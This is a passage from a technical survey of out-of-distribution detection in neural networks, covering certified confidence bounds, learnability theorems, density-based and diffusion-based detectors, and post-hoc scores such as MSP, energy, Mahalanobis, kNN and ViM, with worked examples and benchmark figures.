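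Rashid and colleagues trained the added class on 300,000 assorted images to make it useful at shorter distances, then tested the resulting network on noise multiplied by 10,000. On all five datasets, FPR@95 was 0% for PreLoad and at least 99.4% for ordinary networks. An added class without the squaring averaged 20% over five runs on CIFAR-10, with an error bar of the same size. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give those figures.

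The squaring made little difference on realistic images. Averaged over six test collections, FPR@95 for CIFAR-10 was 51.1% for an ordinary network, 5.7% for the plain added class and 6.0% for PreLoad. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network seems to come from the extra training images, while the squared features help with inputs extremely far from the training data.

### Certified bounds on confidence

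ACET's results on worst-case noise depend on how well the tester searches for the worst case. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, altered house-number images to raise the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET. They changed each colour value by at most 0.01, and the AUROC was still 0.88. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, ran a similar test with the same limit and got an AUROC of 0.046. They had retrained the network with a different architecture and different outlier images, and had also changed the set of attacks, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from better attacks. Either way, a test of this kind can never rule out a better attack.

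A certified bound is a calculated ceiling that the network's confidence cannot exceed on any image whose colour values stay within a set limit of the original's. To calculate it, Bitterwolf and colleagues replace each colour value with an interval, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and work out the range of values that each layer could then produce.

In the small network from the previous section, the cat logit is 2*a* − *b* and the dog logit is *b* − *a*, so the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 3*a* − 2*b*. If *a* and *b* can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, this gap is at most 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1 and at least 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. The network's confidence therefore can't exceed 0.731 for any input in that range. In a deep network, the intervals can widen at every layer, and the upper bound on confidence may end up too high to be useful.

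The GOOD training method lowers the guaranteed upper bound on a network's confidence for a large collection of assorted photographs. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% confidence on one picture of a chimpanzee, even if each colour value changed by up to 0.01. A version trained on handwritten digits averaged 98.4% confidence on digits and 27.1% on handwritten letters, which it had never seen, while an ordinary network averaged 91.5% on the letters. The guarantee for letters was much weaker than the 27.1% average suggests. If every letter had the highest confidence the bound allowed for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the AUROC for separating digits from letters would be only 0.033.

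GOOD has to use fairly shallow networks to keep the intervals narrow, which limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid this by leaving the classifier alone and certifying a second, smaller network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is ID. The final probability of class y is

p(y | x) = q(x) · p_c(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K,

where p_c is the classifier's own probability. When q is low, the result is close to uniform whatever the classifier's output. With ten classes and a guarantee that q stays below 0.2 around an image, the confidence cannot exceed 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 / 10 = 0.28.

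The same design also works for inputs very far from the training data. The last hidden layer of the second network ends in ReLUs, so its features are never negative, and they grow along almost every ray. Meinke and colleagues make all the weights on these features negative, which drives q towards zero and the confidence towards 1/K.

On ImageNet photographs of nine types of animals, the ProoD method had an accuracy of 97.25%, against 96.34% for an ordinary network. With flowers, aircraft and cars as OOD images, its AUROC was between 0.969 and 0.999, and its guaranteed AUROC was between 0.575 and 0.674 for changes to the images of up to 0.01. A network trained for low confidence on real outlier images did about as well on unaltered pictures, but its AUROC fell to between 0.002 and 0.018 under attack.

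A guaranteed AUROC of 0.6 is much better than no guarantee, but it is too low to rely on in practice. ProoD also needs a suitable collection of outliers for training, and it does not protect ID images from manipulation. Meinke and colleagues add that no method at the time could give a useful guarantee for FPR@95 under attack. A year later, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) similarly reported that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarially trained networks when the permitted change was 8/255, about three times the limit of 0.01.

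### Drift towards a constant prediction

Under many realistic distribution shifts, networks become less confident as the inputs become stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs tend to approach the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss if the network has to ignore its input. For a classifier, this prediction equals the class frequencies in the training set. If 60% of the training photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, it is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog".

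They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as sketches in place of photographs. To measure each shift, they trained a separate classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The more easily this classifier could separate the two, the closer the original network's outputs were to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions, and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Some of the networks predicted a variance as well as a value, and their variance rose as the inputs became stranger, which suggests that the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

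Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how strongly the weights respond to different features. Each layer multiplies its features by a weight matrix and then adds constants called biases. The features of training images lie mostly in the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. The features of unfamiliar images lie less in those directions, so the products are smaller, and the effect builds up over the layers until the biases dominate the output. When they calculated a network's output with all the features in a late layer set to zero, it was close to the optimal constant.

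There were exceptions. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger features, and the outputs moved away from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its estimates moved towards the constant if the pictures were blurred, but away from it if they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier pictures, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

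This is consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks, because Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size, while Hein and colleagues let the size go to infinity. A ReLU network without biases can be unsure about an unfamiliar input and confident about a scaled-up copy of it, because multiplying the input by a positive number t also multiplies the logits by t. Suppose an unfamiliar image lines up poorly with the weights, so its logit gap is only 0.05 and its confidence is 0.512. Multiplying every pixel by 100 leaves the image's direction unchanged but raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.993.

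*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also treats both findings as correct in their own settings. It argues partly that softmax outputs cannot diverge, but this does not help with classifiers, because the theorem already concerns softmax probabilities and shows them approaching 1. Its other reasons, that normalisation limits the features and that biases dominate in high dimensions, fit the evidence better. The paper adds that drift to a constant can be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one. This is persuasive for a network that estimates ages, but in a classifier the drift usually lowers confidence, which a detector can use.

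The drift is often too small to make detection reliable. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.949 on test images to 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images, still far from the constant of 0.1. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the test images would also have accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images.

A developer can still take advantage of the drift by choosing a loss whose best constant prediction is a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict rewards of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. As they added noise to the images, this network abstained more often, while a standard classifier never did.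 They say they cannot yet predict which kinds of shift will produce the drift.

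## Can the boundary be learned from training data alone?

A developer cannot tell from ID data alone where the boundary should be. The guarantees researchers have proved all require a further assumption about the OOD inputs, such as a minimum distance from the ID inputs. Developers would still need such an assumption if they had more training data, or even if they knew the exact density p(x) of the ID inputs.

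### One training set, two possible worlds

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study algorithms that train only on labelled ID examples and return a classifier with one extra label for "OOD". An unknown share of the test inputs comes from an OOD distribution. The classifier's risk is its average loss on all the test inputs, which is its error rate if every mistake counts equally. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the risk approaches the lowest value that any available classifier could reach. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

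The impossibility results come from situations that produce identical training data but require different detectors. In the first section's example of two bell curves, ID values are centred on 0 and OOD values on 2. Suppose that 1% of test inputs are OOD in one world and 99% in another. The rule with the fewest errors accepts values below about 3.3 in the first world, but only those below about −1.3 in the second. A detector should therefore accept an input of 0 in the first world and flag it in the second, but it can't tell from the training data which world it is in.

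A rule's error rates in these two worlds add up to the share of ID inputs it flags plus the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Because the curves overlap, that sum is at least 31.7% for any single rule, whereas using the best rule for each world would give a total of 1.9%. A larger training set cannot close the gap. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for any overlapping pair of ID and OOD distributions if α can take any value and the available classifiers include one that is perfect on ID inputs and one that is perfect on OOD inputs. With a single ID class, the rules "accept everything" and "flag everything" are two such classifiers.

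The theorem rules out reaching the optimum, but a detector can still do well. If the two curves were centred 10 apart, the minimum would fall from 31.7% to less than one in a million. The curves would still overlap, because a bell curve never reaches zero. *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) proposes ignoring a small share of each distribution before measuring how far apart they are. Removing the 0.1% of each curve nearest the other would leave a gap of 3.8 between them.

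AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so the corresponding proof changes the OOD distribution instead. Suppose ID inputs are red or blue equally often, and OOD inputs are always red in one world and always blue in the other. A score that ranks red as more anomalous has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, counting ties as half. Ranking blue higher swaps these numbers, and equal scores give 0.5 in both worlds, so no score comes close to 0.75 in both.

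### Separate supports are not enough

The same difficulty can arise even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. In one world, the ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the OOD inputs are all near 5. In another, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into two million tiny pieces separated by thin gaps. A random half of the pieces contain ID inputs, and the rest contain OOD inputs. A thousand training examples would look much the same in both worlds. A new input of 0.6137 is certainly ID in the first world, but it could easily be either in the second. The same argument works for a larger training set if the pieces are smaller.

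Suppose a detector accepts a fraction f of the interval. It wrongly flags 1 − f of the ID inputs in the first world and wrongly accepts about f of the OOD inputs in the second. If half of the test inputs are OOD, its error rate is at least (1 − f)/2 in the first world and about f/2 in the second, so the error rate must be about 25% or more in at least one of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves more generally that when the OOD share is α, no algorithm keeps its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions with separate supports.

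Fang and colleagues had already proved a similar result for detectors of limited flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of the form "accept everything below a threshold", because no such rule can accept the higher of two points and reject the lower one. A finite VC dimension guarantees learning in ordinary supervised learning but not in OOD detection, even with separate supports. In an earlier version of their paper, Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if the family always contained a perfect detector, but Garov and Chaudhuri found a counterexample with a VC dimension of 1.

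In a fully connected network, every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. Fang and colleagues show that some network of this kind can learn detection for all separate supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each colour value has only 256 levels, but there are still 256^3072 possible CIFAR-10 images, a number with about 7,400 digits.

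The lookup table from earlier shows why having a finite number of possible inputs helps. The table never accepts an OOD input, and with enough data it contains almost every ID input it will ever receive. For photographs, the training data would have to include nearly every picture that could occur, and the network would have to be large enough to represent almost any accept-or-reject rule over those pictures. The condition is therefore of no practical help, even though it is mathematically exact.

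### Assumptions that make detection possible

Detection becomes much easier if every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from the ID support. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest, without ever accepting an OOD input. It will wrongly flag ID inputs that are more than τ from every training example, but the developer can estimate how often this happens by testing the detector on new ID data. The developer has no such test for how often it accepts OOD inputs, so the assumption has to rule out those errors.

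How much data this takes depends on the ID distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if the developer can choose a number of training examples in advance that will be enough for any of the possible distributions. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distributions. For example, if the ID data form clusters spread over an unlimited space, the algorithm can keep collecting examples until new ones rarely fall outside the accepted region, but nobody can know in advance how many it will need.

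The table gives their results for data with at least two dimensions.

| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum width |
| Separate supports and a limit on how fast one of the densities changes | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum width |
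| Separate supports and a convex ID support | No | No |
| Separate supports, a convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | No |

The limit on how fast a density changes is called Hölder continuity, and it requires |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ for fixed constants C and γ. When γ = 1, this is a Lipschitz bound. If the ID density satisfies it, the density must fade gradually to zero at the edge of its support, so few ID inputs lie close to any OOD input. This rules out the two-million-piece example once the pieces are small enough for the chosen constants.

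If the ID support is convex, the convex hull of the training data contains no OOD inputs, so a detector can accept everything inside it. But the hull can be too small if most of the data lie on the edge of the support. Garov and Chaudhuri give the example of a disc with nearly all of its probability on the surrounding circle. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses almost all new ID inputs. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density excludes such cases, because the edge then has zero probability.

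A guarantee that holds only once there is enough training data may be useless in high dimensions. The convex hull needs an impractical number of samples there, as the first section explained, and the distance assumption has a similar problem. Suppose the ID inputs lie in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.5. Dividing the cube into cells small enough that any two points in a cell are within τ of each other takes 7 cells per side, or 7¹⁰ ≈ 282 million cells in total. In the worst case, the detector needs an example from most of them.

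Fang and colleagues add two more positive results. If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable under risk exactly when each ID distribution has a rule that is close to optimal both on its own inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if ID and OOD inputs together cover a known region, with no part too sparse or too dense, and if the available classifiers have limited flexibility and always include a perfect one. The developer can then choose the rule that accepts all the training examples and as little else as possible, because anything in the region that is not ID must be OOD.

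Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like these, but they leave testing this to future work. The explanation is reasonable, since the impossibility proofs depend on worst cases that a camera is unlikely to produce. Still, a developer cannot use ID data to check an assumption about OOD inputs, and so cannot know in advance that a detector's favourable conditions will continue to hold.

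### Density as an OOD score

Generative models learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data, and many can also calculate a likelihood, the density that the model assigns to a given input. A detector can flag inputs with low likelihood, but *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any fixed ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. One example is an OOD distribution that produces only inputs the detector accepts. Such a distribution can exist even if the model's density exactly matches the true density of the ID data.

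The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, p(x | OOD) / p(x), because flagging inputs with a high ratio catches the most OOD inputs for any given rate of false alarms (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that if the OOD density is constant, ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by low ID density. A density detector is therefore optimal when OOD inputs are spread uniformly. For raw images, a uniform distribution means that every colour value is random, which looks like television static, and few developers need to detect such images.

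In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that the method failed in practice because image models often assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar datasets than to their training data. Huang, He and Lui describe one way this can happen in variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and then reconstruct it. The likelihood combines how well the model reconstructs the pixels with how usual the code is. The pixel term dominates, so an unfamiliar picture with simple textures can get a high likelihood even if its code is unusual.

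Researchers disagreed about whether the failures came from the models or from using density at all. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that small errors in the estimated density are enough to explain the failures, according to Fang and colleagues. That may well be true of the models people tested, but three simple examples show that even a perfectly estimated density can be a poor out-of-distribution score.

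### A thousand dimensions

In a Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin, but samples almost never fall near it. The squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so the distance is usually close to √1000 ≈ 31.6. Nearly all samples are between 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin. The density at 31.6 is about 10²¹⁷ times lower than at the origin, but samples fall around that distance because the space there has vastly more volume than the space near the origin.

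A detector that flags low density would never flag the origin, even though no realistic sample would land there. In another 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test, which flags inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. In the Gaussian example, the test flags points whose distance from the origin is far from 31.6.

Li and colleagues object that distance from the origin is only one of many features the test could use. The average of the coordinates is another. For samples from this Gaussian, it is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the origin looks typical by this measure. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is exactly √1000 from the origin, which is as typical as possible, but the average of its coordinates is about 32 standard deviations too high. Typicality fixes the problem at the origin, but the developer still has to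 decide which features to test.

### A change of coordinates

Density also depends on how the data are measured. If F(x) is the probability that a random ID value is at most x, then replacing each value x with u = F(x) makes the density constant. The new density is p(x) / F′(x), which equals 1 wherever p(x) is positive because F′(x) = p(x).

A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is 90 times as dense at 0 as at 3. If we replace each value with the fraction of the distribution below it, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes about 0.9987, and both have a density of 1. The new values can be converted back, so no information is lost, but density no longer distinguishes the two points. Other changes of coordinates can even reverse the order, making the denser of two points the less dense one, as Järve and colleagues illustrate. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan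 and Dinh, 2021) bases its argument on changes of this kind. Such changes also occur in practice, since image formats routinely rescale brightness nonlinearly.

The likelihood ratio avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which helps explain why researchers turned to ratios. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared the likelihood under the main model with that under a background model, which captures general image statistics but not the content that matters. Suppose a dog photograph has a log-likelihood of −3,000 under the main model and −3,500 under the background model, while a photograph of an empty sky has log-likelihoods of −2,000 and −2,100. The sky has the higher likelihood, but the main model improves on the background model by 500 for the dog and only 100 for the sky. A detector that uses this difference would rank the sky as more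 anomalous.

Huang, He and Lui note that these methods use prior knowledge about images to choose the baseline. The ratio is optimal only if the background model matches the OOD distribution, so choosing a background model amounts to guessing what OOD inputs will look like.

### Two bell curves

The third example uses the bell curves centred on 0 and 2 again, with a detector that scores inputs by their true ID density. This density falls as an input gets farther from 0 in either direction, so the detector ranks inputs by |x|. Its AUROC is about 0.855.

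The likelihood ratio is e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the best detector ranks inputs by x. Its AUROC is about 0.921. The density detector does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, −2 is about 400 times more likely to be ID than OOD, while 2 is about seven times more likely to be OOD.

Li and colleagues use this example to show that a worse model can be a better detector. If the developer fits a bell curve with the wrong centre, at −1, the AUROC rises to 0.919, because most OOD values are now much further from the centre than most ID values. As the centre moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921. An equal mistake in the other direction, with the centre at 1, gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The developer cannot tell which mistakes help detection without knowing where the OOD values are.

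### Better models that detect worse

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They modelled the features that a ResNet50 computes for ImageNet photographs as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. They then gradually changed the clusters from their measured shape to a perfectly round one. The mixture fitted new ID data worse and worse, but its AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD, the hand-picked collection of unseen classes, kept improving.

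They also trained normalising flows of several sizes on celebrity photographs and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. A normalising flow is a network that can run backwards, which lets us calculate likelihoods exactly. The models with the worst fit detected OOD images poorly. As the fit improved, detection improved at first and then declined.

In a third experiment they tested the Diffusion Transformer, a model that generates realistic images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its error can serve as an OOD score. The model, which was trained on ImageNet, detected photographs from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately, even though it had never trained on that collection.

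Part of the problem is that a generative model learns details the developer may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs, an average dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and an average cat breed 5%. A perfect model of the breeds would score a typical dog as 100 times more anomalous than a typical cat, although both are in-distribution. A model of the two species would avoid this, but someone has to decide that only the species matters.

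A better fit does not always make detection worse. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses a diffusion model to assess another network's predictions on scientific data by calculating the likelihood of the input and prediction together. The longer the diffusion model trained, up to 500 epochs (passes through the data), the more closely this likelihood tracked the prediction error. Predicting errors is a different task from detecting OOD inputs, and arguably a more useful one. The result suggests that density can be a useful signal when the model covers the quantities that matter for the task.

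### Newer diffusion methods

Järve and colleagues argue that likelihood may fail only when it is computed on pixels. They instead trained a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.731 with the roles reversed. They claim only that this is competitive with the best existing detectors. The gap shows how much performance depends on which dataset is ID. The method also relies on features that the classifier learned for another purpose, so it cannot detect differences that those features leave out.

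Most other recent diffusion detectors don't use likelihood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that even exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the limitations of earlier likelihood methods. A common alternative is reconstruction error, where the detector adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original.

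Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic show in *DUO* (2026) that this can fail even with a perfect denoiser. They write the average OOD error minus the average ID error as the sum of two terms. The first is a penalty, never negative, for using a denoiser designed for the wrong distribution. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise, which is negative if OOD inputs are easier.

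Suppose ID and OOD values follow bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively, and the detector mixes each value equally with random noise. The ideal ID denoiser has an average squared error of 0.5 on ID values and 0.3125 on OOD values. Using it instead of the ideal OOD denoiser adds 0.1125 to the OOD error, but OOD values are easier to denoise by 0.3, so their total error is still 0.1875 lower. For the same reason, a denoiser trained on detailed photographs can have a lower error on flat, simple images.

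Other detectors use the denoiser's response to its input. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one, which describes how much and in which directions those images differ. DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the denoiser's internal features change when the noisy image changes slightly. Javid and colleagues report that DUO raises the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods and runs more than 30 times faster than EigenScore.

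DUO needs no OOD examples, even to select which layer of the denoiser to measure. It rotates and flips ID images, then selects the layer that best separates the altered images from the originals. This is a sensible substitute for real OOD data, and it worked well on the benchmarks. But it relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar images look like, which cannot be tested with ID data alone.

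## Do a classifier's confidence and features reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier's confidence and features usually reveal inputs that look nothing like its training data. They are much less reliable for new classes that resemble the known ones. Li and colleagues argue that no better formula can fix this, because a classifier only learns what separates its known classes from each other. Recent results mostly support this argument, although large pretrained networks detect more unfamiliar inputs than it might lead us to expect.

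Most of the methods in this section are post-hoc detectors, which need no further training. The developer runs an input through a trained classifier and computes an OOD score from the logits, the features or both.

### Five common scores

In the formulas below, ℓ_c is the logit of class c and z is the feature vector. Higher scores always mean more anomalous inputs.

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

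s(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x)

A classifier's confidence can be used as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that the network will be less confident about them. The score fails when an OOD input contains features that favour one class. It also ignores the overall size of the logits.

The energy score keeps that information:

s(x) = −log Σ_c e^(ℓ_c)

The logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials is close to the largest logit. A photograph of a cat contains many features that raise the cat logit. A picture of an unfamiliar object may contain few features of any known class, in which case all its logits are low. An out-of-distribution input with one large logit still passes as in-distribution.

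The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the input's features to the nearest class average:

s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives differences more weight in directions where the features usually vary little. The formula treats every class as a bell-shaped cluster with the same shape. Σ is also hard to estimate when there are thousands of features.

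The nearest-neighbour (kNN) score makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance to the k-th closest training example:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

In high dimensions, a few training points can be the nearest neighbours of many inputs, which makes some out-of-distribution inputs look deceptively close to the training data.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features and logits:

s(x) = α‖r‖ − log Σ_c e^(ℓ_c)

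The vector r is the part of z that lies outside the main directions in which training features vary, and the constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. ViM uses the length of r but not its direction, so an OOD input whose r has an ordinary length but an unusual direction can go unnoticed.

### The scores on five inputs

Suppose a network that classifies cats and dogs has three features. The cat logit equals the first, the dog logit equals the second, and neither uses the third. In the training data, the features average (4, 1, 0) for cats and (1, 4, 0) for dogs. Within each class, they vary independently, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. For ViM, let r be the third feature and α be 1.

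| Input | Features | MSP score | Energy score | Mahalanobis score | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat (ID) | (4, 1, 0) | 0.05 | −4.05 | 0 | −4.05 |
| Blurred cat (ID) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | 0.50 | −3.19 | 4.5 | −3.19 |
| First aeroplane (OOD) | (−1, −4, 0) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Second aeroplane (OOD) | (4, 1, 3) | 0.05 | −4.05 | 36 | −1.05 |
| Fox (OOD) | (1, 4, 0) | 0.05 | −4.05 | 0 | −4.05 |

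For the typical cat, the probability of "cat" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.953, which gives an MSP score of about 0.05. Its energy score is −log(e⁴ + e¹) = −4.05. The second aeroplane has the same logits, so it gets the same MSP and energy scores. But its third feature is six standard deviations from the cat average, so its Mahalanobis score is 6² = 36.

MSP ranks the blurred cat as the most anomalous of the five, although it is in-distribution. Energy detects the first aeroplane but misses the second, while Mahalanobis and ViM detect both. None of the scores detects the fox, and neither would any other formula based on these features or logits, because the network computes exactly the same features for the fox as for an average dog.

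### No score is best everywhere

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) compared all five scores on a ResNet-18 (a small image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR@95, so lower is better.

| Score | House numbers | Scenes (iSUN) | Scenes (Places365) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5% | 54.6% | 62.6% | 66.5% |
| Energy | 54.0% | 27.5% | 42.8% | 55.2% |
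| Mahalanobis | 16.8% | 7.6% | 85.9% | 35.2% |
| kNN | 27.9% | 24.7% | 44.6% | 37.6% |
| ViM | 25.4% | 30.5% | 47.4% | 25.7% |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the five on one collection of scenes and by far the worst on the other. Both collections are photographs of places, so a developer could hardly have predicted this difference from their content.

How well a score works also depends on the network. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested 17 scores on several architectures, using about 1% of ImageNet's training images as the reference set where a score needed one. The kNN score's average AUROC was 0.836 on one vision transformer and 0.448, worse than chance, on another. Using the full training set as the reference raised the second network's AUROC to 0.778. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that none of the nearly 40 methods in their benchmark was best overall.

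### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the fact that neither kind of score measures whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a logit score measures how unsure the network is between its known labels. Inputs from a different distribution often do have distant features or uncertain labels, but a classifier can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog.

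To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with an accuracy of 0.95. They then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Nearly every dog was like the fox in the example above, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require any of the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

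Li and colleagues ran a broader test on four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then measured its AUROC on new images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector would not have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections, and its remaining error estimates the limit for feature-based methods. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any such method, which is slightly too strong because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better.

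The oracle also did much better than the Mahalanobis score, because only a few directions in feature space separate ID from OOD images, and the Mahalanobis score adds up differences in all directions. To measure the effect of the extra directions, Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD images to find the main directions of variation, kept whichever number of them (between 32 and 256) worked best, and recomputed the score. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

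A developer needs to know which OOD inputs to expect before using this procedure. Keeping the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, the hand-picked collection of unseen classes, worsened detection of textures and nature photographs.

### Unsure about the label

Logit scores have the same problems because the network computes its logits from its features. They also mix uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity. The first section gave two examples from the same paper, ImageNet photographs with several correct labels (an AUROC of about 0.6 against unseen classes) and striped textures. In a third example, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it did real trucks.

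Li and colleagues measured FPR@95 for 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, textures and nature photographs. The average was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for each of the three other logit scores, including energy. On average, these detectors therefore accepted most of the OOD images.

The confusion does little harm if a developer mainly wants to catch wrong answers. Flagging a blurred cat may then be useful, because the network could easily misclassify it. MSP is therefore worth keeping as a detector of likely errors, but it doesn't catch the dogs that the network confidently labelled as trucks.

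### Is the information in the features?

The critique combines two claims that call for different remedies. If ID and OOD inputs have the same features, the developer needs a different network. If their features differ in ways the score does not reflect, a better score could help, provided the developer has some idea which differences to look for.

Large image models often seem to contain the information needed to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 655 mislabelled ImageNet validation images that show something outside the dataset's thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. They tested eight vision-language models, which turn images and phrases into comparable vectors and classify an image by finding the closest class name.

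One detector for these models adds a list of negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. Its score is the share of an image's total similarity that goes to the known names:

Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m))

where a measures the similarity between an image and a phrase, t_c are the known class names and n_m are the negative labels. A low share means that the image is probably OOD. For a cat-dog classifier, a picture of a fox would get a low share if "fox" were on the list, but probably not if the list contained only things like "teapot".

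The choice of list made a huge difference. The table shows the average FPR@95 over the eight models.

| Negative labels | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None (best logit score for each model) | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike any known class | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true labels of the OOD images | 13.8% |

With the true labels, the best model accepted only 6.0% of the OOD images. Its image vectors already contained the necessary information, but the other lists lacked the right names. This fits the second claim much better than the first. It also agrees with the point from learning theory in the previous section that a detector needs some assumption about the OOD inputs.

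Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in document, text and image classifiers. He switched off parts of each network's attention mechanism and recorded how its features changed. A linear classifier given OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs using these changes, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 settings. No detector fitted only to ID data came close overall. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, but its findings agree with the image results.

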